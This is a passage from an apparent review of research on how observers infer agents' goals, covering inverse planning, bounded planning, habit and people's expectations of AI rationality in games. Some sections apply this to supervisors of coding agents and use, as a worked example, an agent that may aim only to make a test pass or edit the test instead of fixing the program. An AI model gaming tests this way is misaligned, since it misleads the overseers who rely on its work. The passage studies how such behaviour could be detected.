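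The model reaches the same conclusion by estimating the student's beliefs and desires together. It assumes that each step takes him a little effort, that he sees only what is in his line of sight, and that he updates his beliefs when he turns the corner. Walking past the Korean truck would make sense only if he hoped to find something better, so turning back when he sees the Lebanese truck suggests that it wasn't what he had hoped for.

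Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in many such scenes. In a second experiment, 176 people knew which of three food carts someone preferred, saw only the path that person took while looking for food, and judged where the carts were. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones, again by correlating each model's predictions with people's average ratings.

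| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing the effort of walking worsens the judgments about the carts the most. If walking takes no effort, a detour is weak evidence about what the walker hoped to find. People's answers therefore seem to depend on assuming that the agent saves effort. This supports Csibra's view in *Cognitive science* (2017), a commentary on the study, that rationality is central to how people explain actions.

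In two places, the fit is looser than the table suggests. A formula that used only the direction of movement matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, although Baker and colleagues had to fit five weights to those ratings to achieve that. The desire ratings varied mainly between seven broad types of scene, such as going straight to the near truck or checking behind the building and returning. Within a type, the model's predictions of desire were almost unrelated to people's ratings, so the 0.91 reflects far fewer distinct cases than the number of scenes implies.

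Baker and colleagues also left out five of the 78 possible scenes because the path was inconsistent with rational behavior, and analyzed the other 73. That is reasonable for a test of how people interpret sensible behavior, but it means the correlations don't describe what people conclude when an agent's path makes no sense.

Supervisors of coding agents make inferences similar to those in the cart experiment. If an agent opens a folder, looks at two files and leaves, a supervisor may conclude that the bug isn't there. That inference is sound only if the agent read the files properly and would have stayed if it had found the bug. Participants in the experiment could assume both, because the instructions stated that the walker would keep searching until he found the best open cart.

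### Effort, reward and infants

According to the naive utility calculus, a related theory by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, people assume that others choose whatever gives them the greatest reward after subtracting the cost, much like the rational planner defined earlier. Observers can then infer both the reward and the cost from a single choice. In one task from this research, participants watch an astronaut cross different kinds of alien terrain on the way to a space station, sometimes collecting care packages. From the route, they judge how tiring each terrain is and how much the astronaut wants each package.

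If an astronaut makes a hard detour to collect a package, the package must be worth more to them than the extra effort. If they walk past it, either the package is worth little to them or the ground around it is too difficult, and an observer can't tell which from one path. If the astronaut crosses the same ground on another path to reach something else, that would suggest the package was worth little to them. The same ambiguity arises when a coding agent leaves a bug unfixed.

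People expect others to act efficiently from early in life. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), by the age of five children attribute beliefs and desires to others by assuming that people plan their actions to get the most reward for the least effort. Infants have a simpler expectation. Gergely, Csibra and colleagues, whose work Baker and colleagues (2009) review, found that infants between six and twelve months old expected even plain two-dimensional shapes to take the efficient route to a goal, and to change route when the surroundings changed. The infants could work out the surroundings, the action or the goal from the other two.

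The infants in those experiments may have been reacting to the strangeness of the actions and not to their inefficiency, because all the actions they saw were odd or infrequent. *Do Infants Really Expect Agents to Act Efficiently?* removed this problem by giving an agent two identical objects, both of which it could get with ordinary actions. One object took less physical effort to get in the first experiment and less mental effort in the second. In both, 16-month-olds expected the agent to choose the easier one. Because the objects were identical, only the difference in effort could have guided that expectation, so this is unusually direct evidence that people expect agents to minimize effort.

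Infants apply the expectation to moving shapes, so it evidently doesn't require a human body or face, or much experience with the object. It's therefore plausible that adults would extend it to an unfamiliar AI agent. But adults also know that software has bugs, which could make them doubt the expectation in a way that an infant watching a triangle would not.

### Building the model from a description

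Researchers wrote the earlier models by hand, specifying the map, possible goals and costs for each experiment. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) automated this step with LIRAS, a system that uses a language model to translate a verbal description and a series of images into a formal model of the agent and its surroundings. A separate program then does the inverse planning.

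A sentence can change what people infer from an action. In one set of puzzles, a player collects keys to unlock doors and reach one of four gems. The player walks up a few steps and turns right instead of taking a closer key on the left that would have worked for most of the gems. People who have read that each key opens only one door think the player wants gem B. If the rules say that keys can be reused, people think gems A and B are about equally likely, although the animation is the same. The model LIRAS made the same adjustment.

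Across five versions of the key puzzle, LIRAS's correlation with people's average ratings ranged from 0.74 to 0.79. The correlation between two halves of the human participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.80, so people's own disagreement left little room for improvement. In the food truck and astronaut scenarios, LIRAS's correlations were between 0.75 and 0.87. When Ying and colleagues kept the formal model but asked the language model to guess the answer instead of calculating it, the correlations fell sharply, to 0.03 for the student's beliefs. LIRAS's accuracy evidently depended mostly on the explicit calculation.

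Ying and colleagues report that LIRAS outperformed the alternatives in every domain, but their results are more mixed. OpenAI's o3, answering directly, matched people slightly better on the astronaut's costs, on puzzles where keys opened doors of a different color, and on puzzles with two players. It did much worse on the trucks and on the astronaut's rewards. o3 is a 2025 model, so the comparison is weak evidence about what current models can do. LIRAS also needed explicit rules that people would take for granted, such as that agents can't walk through buildings.

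In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the language model instead proposes the agent's possible preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under each one. This shows that a program can do inverse planning without a hand-built map, but the study tested models against an ideal calculation and had no human observers, so it isn't evidence about how people think.

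The key puzzles mainly show that observers quickly revise their idea of what is efficient when they learn a new rule. A supervisor learns about a coding agent's surroundings largely through text, including its instructions, tool list and permissions. If the supervisor learns that the test files are read-only, opening one no longer looks like a step toward editing it. Inverse planning predicts that the supervisor will then be less suspicious, which a researcher could check.

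Recent studies also look beyond maps. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with building blocks. Participants either saw an agent's first action and judged which of two structures it meant to build, or saw the finished structure and judged which first action had led to it. An inverse-planning model matched their answers better than simple heuristics did. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) found that when two people act together, a model has to represent their relationship to explain what observers infer about their goals and costs. The maze experiments left out relationships, which may also matter when people interpret a coding agent's actions, since it always works for somebody.

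### Whether people expect too much rationality of each other

A theory can say that observers assume rationality without saying that the people they observe are rational, as Baker (2012) points out in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Baker describes the observer's method as "explanation by rationalization", or attributing whatever mental states make the behavior look most sensible. If people explain all behavior this way, they should misjudge one another whenever human behavior isn't sensible, and their errors about AI agents may not be specific to AI.

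*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about how language models predict people, but it also brings together two relevant sets of human data. In the first, people chose between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. Across 9,831 problems, the share of people choosing each gamble correlated at only 0.48 with a rule that always takes the higher expected value.

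The second data set comes from a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues, in which participants ranked 47 choices that another person had made among bundles of candy by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one particular candy. For example, giving up two other candies to get it is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. Liu and colleagues report that the participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of models that assume a rational chooser. When the items were electric shocks instead of candies, the correlation was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on the model.

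The two figures come from different people doing different tasks, so they can't show that people are about half as rational as others believe. Choosing between gambles is known to be difficult, and someone who prefers a safe $5 to a risky $10 may just dislike risk, which needn't be irrational. Choosing a favorite candy is easy, and observers are probably right to assume that people do it sensibly. The models that fit the rankings so well also assume that the chooser occasionally makes mistakes, so a high correlation doesn't mean that observers expected perfection.

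Showing that people overestimate each other's rationality would require asking them to predict other people's choices among the same gambles. Liu and colleagues gave this task to language models but not to human participants. The models did expect too much rationality when they reasoned step by step. Evidence from other decision problems gives some reason to doubt that people would do the same. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's average predictions were substantially more accurate for other people's choices than for a generative AI's. People may have learned where other humans tend to go wrong and have no such experience with AI.

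Baker and colleagues offer a compromise in the food-truck paper. People may plan well when they walk toward food, and observers may be right to assume so, but observers may then make the same assumption about decisions involving money and risk, where it fails. They suggest that experiments showing human irrationality are striking because we intuitively expect people to be more rational. This explanation fits the available data but remains a hypothesis. People could also be wrong to extend the assumption to language-model agents.

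### From animated figures to coding agents

The main limit of this research is that nearly all of it concerns simple figures with few possible actions. Researchers chose the models, and fitted values such as β, to match people's judgments about dots, triangles and cartoon astronauts. None of these experiments asked anyone to infer the goal of a language-model agent or predict its next command. The close fits show that people can reason this way when the scene is clear and the goals are listed, but they don't show that a supervisor does so while reading hundreds of lines of an agent's output.

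Costs, meaning whatever a rational planner would try to minimize, are harder to specify for a coding agent than for an agent in a maze. In a maze, anyone can see that one path is longer than another, so it is safe to model the observers and the agent as agreeing about path length. A coding agent's costs might be time, money or the amount of text it has to process, and the supervisor can't see whether any of these affects its choices. Nothing in the loop that runs the agent makes it pick the plan with the lowest cost.

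The supervisor may use their own sense of effort to predict what an agent will do. In their 2009 paper, Baker and colleagues leave open whether people apply a general theory of rational action or imagine what they would do themselves, since inverse planning is compatible with both. The two methods give much the same answer for a figure in a maze, but they may give different answers for a coding agent. A developer who finds it tedious to read forty files might expect the agent to skip them and edit the test, even though the agent can read them in a few seconds.

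## How observers allow for inefficient or unthinking agents

A Boltzmann-rational planner makes only random mistakes, and makes serious ones less often than minor ones. Real agents often make more systematic mistakes, such as moving in their own odd way, planning too few steps ahead, or repeating what worked before. Psychologists have tested whether observers allow for such patterns, nearly always using animated figures or stories and videos about people.

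### Judging an agent by its own usual style

Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, proposed that observers learn how a particular agent usually moves and expect it to be efficient relative to that baseline. For example, an observer who has learned that someone takes a wide turn around every corner would not look for a reason behind each detour. In the first experiment, people quickly learned an agent's quirks and discounted them when interpreting its actions. In the second, people explained the agent's movements in their own words. Whether they gave a goal as the reason for a superfluous movement depended on how efficient the agent was relative to its own baseline, not on how far its path was from the shortest one. The published work is a one-page abstract with no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the strength of the effect is unclear.

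In the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues, by contrast, people inferred from a repeated detour that the dot had a goal along the way. The two results are compatible if observers notice where the extra movement happens. The dot's detours kept passing through one spot, which suggests a goal there, whereas a quirk appears wherever the agent goes. If a coding agent opens a log file before every repair, even when the log is irrelevant, a supervisor may come to treat this as its style.

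### Planning only a few steps ahead

Someone who locks themselves out of their house still wants to get in. A planner that works out the whole route in advance would have brought the keys, and a random slip is a poor explanation for walking all the way to the bus stop without them. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a model of an observer who assumes that the agent plans only so far. The agent draws a search budget, which is the number of situations it will consider before acting. It explores that many, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. During the search, it chooses which situation *s* to explore next with probability

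P(*s*) ∝ exp(−(*c*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)) / γ)

Here *c*(*s*) is the cost of reaching situation *s*, *h*(*s*) is a rough estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. The formula resembles the one for a Boltzmann-rational planner, but the randomness is in the planning, and the agent follows its plan once it has one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the limited-planning model on puzzles in which a figure tries to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so wasting one can put a gem out of reach. In a small pilot, eight people judged the figure's goal in ten sequences, six of which contained detours or failures. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with the limited-planning model and 0.51 with a Boltzmann-rational one. In one sequence, the figure picked up a key and then turned back for a second key, which it needed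 only for the blue gem. People switched their guess to the blue gem. The Boltzmann-rational model still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because an agent that slips at random may well undo its last few steps.

A larger study, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), also allowed for an agent that carries out the wrong action or briefly confuses its goal with a similar one. Eighteen people judged the gem puzzles, and 27 watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. After the researchers tuned every model to people's answers, the model that included every type of error had a correlation with those answers of 0.87 for the gem puzzles and 0.86 for the blocks.

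In the most telling sequence, the figure uses a key on the first of two doors to the red gem when it should have collected two other keys first, and it gets stuck at the second door. People named the red gem as its goal as soon as the first door opened, although the figure could no longer reach it. The Boltzmann-rational model increasingly favored the yellow gem, the only one the figure could still reach without a key. Similarly, when the agent stacked "paer", people concluded it was trying to spell "pear", while the Boltzmann-rational model favored "reap" because that word was fewer moves away.

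The additions didn't help with simple slips, such as a few false steps, where models with only random action errors matched people slightly better. People were also better at inferring the goal than at diagnosing the mistake. In the block task, participants noticed a mistake 70% of the time when there was one, but correctly identified a wrong action as the cause only 20% of the time. The cause could matter to a supervisor who has to predict how an agent will behave on its next task, because an agent that deleted a file because it didn't look ahead will probably do so again, while one that deleted it by accident may not.

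### Habit

An agent that can do only a limited amount of search still plans. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) asked whether observers also recognize habit, where an agent repeats a previously rewarded action without working out its consequences. A habitual agent can ignore a better option that it knows about.

Their first experiment is close to the test that Datteri proposed for robots, except that the agent was a person going home from work. On a map, 264 people saw the commuter take the shorter of two routes either two or eight times before a shortcut opened. After two trips, 94% of participants predicted that the commuter would take the shortcut, and after eight, 86% did. In both cases, most people therefore expected the commuter to respond as a planner would.

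Participants then learned that the commuter had kept to the old route, and wrote down why they thought this had happened. In the two groups, 43% and 57% used words such as "habit", "routine" or "usual". Many people therefore explained the choice by habit even though they had not used habit to predict it. Their original predictions may also have overestimated how readily people switch routes. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the new shortcuts. But that study used a different maze, and nobody measured what commuters would do in this one.

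When the instructions explained that a commuter named Bob might form a habit, 51 people thought he was more likely to ignore a shortcut the longer he had been commuting. The average correlation between days of commuting and predicted probability was 0.57, although the probability leveled off at about a half. Another 33 people, whose instructions didn't mention habit, gave answers that barely depended on the number of days (a correlation of 0.06).

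People considered habit more readily, and without being prompted, when predicting how someone would open a door. In these experiments, a new employee has heard that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if the knobs at his home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counter-clockwise, so in the second case they leaned slightly toward expecting the mistake. In a further experiment in which he was used to turning knobs counter-clockwise, the average was 33 when he was in a rush and 64 when he hesitated first. People also thought the mistake more likely when he was preoccupied with a meeting.

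Gershman and colleagues suggest that people may associate habit with short, everyday actions and planning with finding a route. If so, it is unclear whether people would expect a coding agent to act from habit or to plan, since opening a file is short and routine but fixing a program is not. The cues that a person is acting from habit are also hard to apply to AI agents. Haste and distraction make a person more likely to fall back on habit, but a quick response from a language model may only mean that it runs on fast hardware.

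### Scripts and kinds of mind

People often see one another as following a script. In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, Ullman and Bass (2024) asked 2,962 Americans what share of their interactions in the past week had been with someone who seemed to be acting automatically. The average answer was about 45%, but few people answered near the average, and most responses clustered around 30% or 70%. Many of the examples participants gave came from shops and customer service. One participant wrote that their boss repeats himself daily, "almost like he is a machine".

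In a second study, 309 people rated how automatic the speakers in short video clips seemed. When Ullman and Bass split the raters into random halves, the two halves' average ratings of the 90 clips correlated at 0.94. As with the ratings of Ellis the robot, the correlation between single raters would be much lower, at about 0.2. The ratings may still be wrong, because nobody established which speakers really were on autopilot. The two studies do show that it is ordinary for people to judge that someone else is only following a script.

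*Mental inference* (Burger and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) treats this sort of judgment as one case of a more general inference. In its model, an observer considers several kinds of mind that would each produce different behavior, and uses Bayes' rule to decide between them, just as inverse planning decides between goals. Participants watched short videos in the style of Heider and Simmel's 1944 film, in which moving geometric shapes look like characters. After a few seconds, they could accurately infer what an agent was able to represent. This suggests that people don't need to be told whether they are watching a planner. But the right answer is known for an animated agent because its designers chose its capacities, while even specialists disagree about the capacities of a language-model agent.

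People also care what kind of process drives an agent when they can see that process directly. In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) showed 598 people pairs of maze-solving agents and the programs that controlled them. When choosing the better program, participants considered both how it worked and how well it performed. Supervisors of coding agents usually have to infer the process from the agent's behavior.

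### Is it a planner or a script?

The failing test example shows how hard that inference may be. As before, the supervisor sets β at 0.5, so an agent whose only goal is a passing test opens the test file first 73% of the time, and one whose goal is to repair the program does so 27% of the time. The supervisor now also considers a third possibility, a fixed script that opens the test file first 90% of the time whatever the goal. The supervisor gives the script a prior probability of 10% and divides the other 90% equally between the two goals.

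Suppose the agent opens the test file first on two tasks in a row. The script makes this 0.9² = 0.81 likely. For a planner, the likelihood is the average of 0.73² and 0.27², or 0.30. The probability of the script is now

(0.1 × 0.81) / (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.30) = 0.23.

After four such actions it is 0.33. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for a supervisor who expects a more reliable planner.

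| Test-file actions in a row | Belief in the script, β = 0.5 | Belief in the script, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

With β at 0.5, it takes eight repetitions for the script to become the more likely explanation, and with a prior of 1% it would take nineteen. The supervisor is slow to stop believing that the agent plans because a planner that only wants the test to pass behaves much like the script. Each repetition mostly makes the supervisor more confident that the agent has that goal, and only slightly favors the script. After four actions, a supervisor who assumes that the agent is a planner would be 98% sure that it only wants the test to pass, although it may just open test files first.

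When β is 2, repeated test-file actions never make the script the more likely explanation. A planner that reliable would open the test file 98% of the time, more often than the script does, so after an initial rise, the script's probability falls as the run gets longer.

The supervisor learns much more from a task on which the two explanations predict different actions. Suppose that on the fifth task, opening the source file first is the more efficient plan for either goal, again by 4 units to 6. Both planners would then open the test file first only 27% of the time, but the script would still do so 90% of the time. If the agent opens the test file first, the supervisor's belief in the script (with β at 0.5) rises from 0.33 to 0.63, a bigger change than the first four actions produced together. A supervisor who had never considered a script would have given that action a 27% chance.

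The new shortcut served the same purpose in the commuting experiment. Until it opened, the commuter was taking the shortest route. A planner would have done the same, so the repeated trips weren't evidence against planning. They mattered only to someone who believes that repetition creates habits. Mentioning habit to Bob's observers may have worked by bringing that belief to mind, or in Bayesian terms, by raising a prior that had been close to zero.

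### Predicting goal-directed and repetitive programs

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared how people predict fixed routines and goal-directed behavior. They wrote ten programs that move a figure around a grid containing colored blocks. Some programs follow a fixed pattern, such as going up to a wall and then back down. Others search for the shortest path to a goal, such as carrying a green block to a corner. Ten people then acted out their own versions of the routines. In one study, 25 participants watched about twenty steps of a person's moves and predicted the next five. Another study used the same procedure with moves generated by the programs.

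The human predictors were compared with ROTE, a method that has a language model write many short programs that could have produced the observed steps. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to weight each program by how well it fits those steps, and combines the programs' forecasts. It works like inverse planning, with programs in place of goals. Averaged over all the routines, ROTE and the human predictors were about equally accurate in both studies, but they did well on different routines. When predicting human players, people were much better than ROTE on goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, while ROTE did better on some repetitive tasks, such as walking in an L-shape.

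People fell short of ROTE on repetitive routines, even though they had seen three earlier sequences from the same agent and ROTE had seen none. People may look for a goal by default and be slow to see that a patrol has none, which would fit the commuting experiment.

However, the comparison shows only where people did better or worse than ROTE. Jha and colleagues told the language model to assume that the agent followed fixed rules, which suits a patrol, and they used a small model that may have struggled with the goal-directed tasks. People could have predicted patrols and block-moving equally accurately and still have lost to ROTE on patrols and beaten it on block-moving. They also did much better than ROTE at predicting a clockwise patrol, which is as repetitive as any of the routines. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction doesn't account for all the differences.

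The distinction between scripted and goal-directed agents is blurry. One of the ten programs patrols clockwise by following the wall, and another plans a path from corner to corner while avoiding colored blocks. An observer could easily think both follow the same routine. People's errors would be better evidence than their scores of which kind of agent they assume by default. Someone who expects a goal should wrongly predict that a patrolling figure will turn aside for a nearby block, and someone who expects a script should fail to predict when a goal-directed figure will turn aside.

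Jha and colleagues also tested ROTE on language-model agents doing chores in a simulated house. ROTE correctly predicted the agent's next tool, out of 19, 54% of the time, compared with 33% for the best language model asked directly for a prediction. Short programs therefore predicted a good deal of what these agents did, although ROTE did worse when its programs had to follow a fixed set of rules. No people made predictions in this test, so it can't show whether a human observer would see such an agent as a planner, a script or something else. A language-model agent may not fit the description of a planner or a script well, since it can respond flexibly to a new situation but also act differently when it runs the same task again.

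## How rational people expect AI to be

Someone watching an AI agent for the first time already has some idea of how sensibly it will behave. In inverse planning, that idea sets β, the reliability the observer expects of the agent, and affects how seriously they consider that the agent may be following a script. Researchers have measured such expectations mostly with rating scales and economic games. Participants were thinking about AI in general, about chatbots, or about robots, so the results apply only indirectly to an agent that works through a long task.

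### Reason and feeling

People think of AI as much less emotional than humans. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026) asked 100 people to rate what decisions are largely based on, from 1 ("feeling") to 9 ("reason"). About half rated a typical person's decisions and the rest rated AI's. The average was 4.33 for the person and 8.35 for AI, and the ratings of AI varied less.

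On that scale, people could rate reason higher only by rating feeling lower. In a second study, 101 people rated the two separately, for both AI and a typical person. Subtracting the reason rating from the feeling rating gives a score between −8 and 8. AI averaged −5.78 and the person 1.68, so the difference between them doesn't depend on the format of the first scale.

These ratings don't necessarily mean that people believe AI is a rational planner, because being driven by reason is different from planning toward a goal. A person driven by jealousy, for example, may plan revenge in great detail. Anyone who thinks that software has no emotions will probably choose a number near "reason", even if they also think that it only follows fixed rules, as a pocket calculator does, without pursuing a goal. The second study's statement about "rational arguments" and the "functionality of the options"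 is a little closer to planning because it implies a comparison of options, but it doesn't mention a goal or the downsides of acting. A supervisor could give AI the highest possible score without having any opinion about whether a coding agent will repair a program or edit its test.

Vijayakumar and colleagues also looked for an effect on behavior by having 626 people play one round of the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer divides a sum of money and a responder either accepts the division or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Every participant was a responder and was offered 10 cents out of a dollar. Of those told that the proposer was a recently developed AI, 49.2% accepted, compared with 37.5% of those told it was another person. The researchers interpret this as people becoming more rational because they expect the AI to be rational.

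But a responder doesn't have to predict anything, because the offer has already been made and 10 cents is more than nothing whoever proposed it. People may have accepted more often because a low offer from a machine is less insulting, or because they don't expect machines to follow norms of fairness. Vijayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations. They also waited until people had accepted or rejected the offer before asking how the proposer made decisions, so some participants may have chosen an answer that justified what they had just done.

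Those later answers also suggest that the general belief weakens in a specific case. On an index like the one in the second study, the AI proposer averaged only −1.27, and individual answers varied widely. The question was also worded differently, which may explain part of the difference. A better test of whether people expect an AI to act rationally would have them make offers to it, since someone who expects a responder to care only about money should offer it a single cent.

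### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In another game, players must predict each other to choose well. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so a player in a large group should pick 33. If the others all reason this way and pick 33, the best choice is 22. Repeating the reasoning leads to 15, and so on down to zero. Zero is the game's Nash equilibrium: if everyone chooses it, nobody can do better by switching. According to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), which uses the game to test language models, people most often stop after one or two steps of this reasoning.

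In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played in groups of three for a prize of £3, against one another and later against two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. Their average choice was 29 against other students and 23 against the chatbots. Three students (4.2%) chose zero against other students, and eleven (15.3%) did so against the chatbots.

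The averages imply that students expected the chatbots to be only a little more rational than their classmates. In a group of three, a player's own number makes up a third of the average, so a choice of *x* hits the target when the other two players average 7*x*/4. A choice of 29 therefore hits the target if the opponents average about 51, and a choice of 23 does so if they average about 40. If the students were aiming for the target, they typically expected their classmates to do no better than random guessers and the chatbots to choose somewhat lower numbers. A student who expected perfectly rational opponents would have chosen zero, but 85% of students chose a higher number.

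Students also differed in ways the averages don't show. Half chose a lower number against the chatbots, by 18 points on average, but about 38% chose a higher one, by 7 points. People also lower their numbers against some human opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an experiment by Agranov and colleagues in which people chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

Of the eleven students who chose zero against the chatbots, six said that the chatbots could reason their way to zero or already knew similar problems. Four others expected cooperation, because players who choose the same number share the prize. This is strange because the prize is fixed, so agreeing on a number doesn't make it larger. Believing that a chatbot is cooperative is also different from believing that it is rational, although either belief can lead a player to choose zero. Vijayakumar and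 colleagues speculate that in games where each player can gain by betraying the other, people who see AI as a rational maximizer will expect betrayal.

Practice may account for part of the drop from 29 to 23. Every student faced the chatbots last, after playing six versions of the game against other students and predicting their classmates' choices. In one of the four sessions, the version that Barak and Costa-Gomes used for comparison was the first game students played, so they had no practice. Without that session's 18 students, the drop shrinks to 4.1 points, and a difference that large would arise about 15% of the time if the type of opponent had no effect (p = 0.153). The increase in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7%, is closer to the usual 5% standard but also misses it (p = 0.066). Leaving out one session doesn't remove the problem, because the remaining students also faced the chatbots last.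 Barak and Costa-Gomes could have avoided it by having half of the students play the chatbots first. Their instructions also introduced the opponents as "advanced language models", which may have encouraged some students to expect clever play.

Barak and Costa-Gomes report that students with high strategic ability were especially likely to choose zero against the chatbots, but the counts in the paper don't agree. Twelve students met all three conditions for high ability, yet the statistical test uses 17, the number who met just one of the conditions. One passage implies that four of the eleven students who chose zero had high ability, and another puts the number at six. The difference isn't statistically significant even as reported (p = 0.066), so it is best to disregard this result.

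### What the models chose

The students who expected sophisticated play were wrong about ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Barak and Costa-Gomes gave both chatbots the game in February 2024, and both chose 50. Claude's explanation was that 100 and 0 were too risky, so it chose the middle. ChatGPT's explanation referred to a strategy "known as the 'centipede game'", which is a different game.

A student who chose zero still won. The average of 0, 50 and 50 is 33.3, and two-thirds of that is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any number below 50 would have won, so a student who expected brilliant opponents earned the same £3 as one who expected random guesses. Winning gave students no reason to revise their mistaken belief, although they could look up the chatbots' choices afterwards. Against four models that all chose 50, a student who chose zero would have lost, because the target would have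 been 26.7, which is closer to 50 than to zero.

Later models play more like the ones those students imagined. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people in this game. According to *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026), five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, each played 16 versions of the game 50 times. In the two-thirds version, the models' average choices ranged from 2.80 to 22.24, while people in the original experiment averaged 36.73. Larger models in Meta's Llama family chose lower numbers than smaller ones, so the strongest current models may well choose lower numbers still. But the set-up also matters. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found that agents built on language models reasoned only zero or one step ahead, which is less than people do.

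A model that chooses a lower number isn't necessarily a better player. In a large group of people who average 36.73, the winning number would be about 24.5, so a model that chose 2.80 would lose to many of them. A rational planner considers how its opponents actually play, so against ordinary people it would choose a number well above zero.

With only two players, the target is always closer to the lower number, so zero can't lose. The five models chose low numbers in this version, but Alekseenko and colleagues found no case of a model correctly explaining why zero is the safe choice. An observer who assumed the models were rational would have predicted their numbers roughly but misjudged how they reached them.

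In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) found that people playing a different game hardly changed their strategies when language models joined. Each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and won a state by making more trips there than the opponent. Just over 200 people entered three tournaments. The first had only human players, the second added one strategy each from several popular language models, and the third had equal numbers of human and model strategies. People took all of the top ten places in every tournament.

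Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people treated the models much like human competitors. That may be right, but keeping the same strategy was also the easiest option, and most opponents in the second tournament were still human. Someone who expects a rational opponent in the guessing game knows to choose a number closer to zero, but there is no such obvious change to make in this game. The result is only weak evidence of how much rationality people expected from the models.

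### Offers that a rational planner would not make

Language models have also played the ultimatum game, and many offered more than either selfishness or ordinary fairness would suggest. If both players care only about money and each knows this about the other, the proposer should offer almost nothing and the responder should accept it. Human proposers usually offer a little over 40%. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to divide sums from $10 to $10,000 and, separately, to state the smallest share they would accept. The models played for themselves in some runs and advised a person in others, and the opponent was either a person or another AI. The table shows the averages.

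| Model | Share offered | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini came close to the selfish prediction, but Mistral and the smaller Llama model gave away more than half. The larger Llama model made two very different kinds of offer, which average out close to what people offer. With $10 to divide and another AI as the responder, it offered about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person.

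Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the most generous offers reflect the risk of rejection, though an observer might take them as a sign of kindness. They describe the reasoning as puzzling to a human observer. In one run, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give the AI responder $9, to make it more likely that the person got something. This is a recognizable plan for reaching a goal, but it assumes a very demanding responder. The larger Llama model gave away most of the money when playing for itself, even though its answers as a responder show that it would accept 10% on average.

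DeepSeek's model made the opposite mistake. When advising a person facing an AI, it recommended offering about 10% of $10, but in the AI's place it accepted no less than 27%. It would therefore have rejected the offer it recommended, leaving both players with nothing.

A forecaster who assumed that the proposer maximizes its own earnings, like a rational player in the theory, would have been far off for most of these models. Seeing a few earlier answers would usually have been enough to forecast well, because most of the models gave nearly the same answer whenever the sum and the players were the same. Five of the six models are small enough to run on a laptop, so the most generous offers may not be typical of stronger models. Araujo and Uhlig didn't ask people to predict the offers, so it is unclear how surprised an ordinary observer would be.

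### What people think a robot should do

People also expect robots to be more calculating than humans about moral choices. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues ran two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants judged a human or a robot that could save several people by sacrificing one. They expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more if it did nothing.

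This fits the picture of a machine that weighs outcomes without emotion, but "expected" here mainly means what the robot ought to do. Someone can believe that a robot should sacrifice one person to save four and still doubt that a real robot would do so. Refusing can also be rational if the agent puts great weight on never killing anyone. The experiments therefore provide evidence about the moral standards people apply to robots, and only indirect evidence about how people predict what robots will do.

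### More intelligent and less coherent

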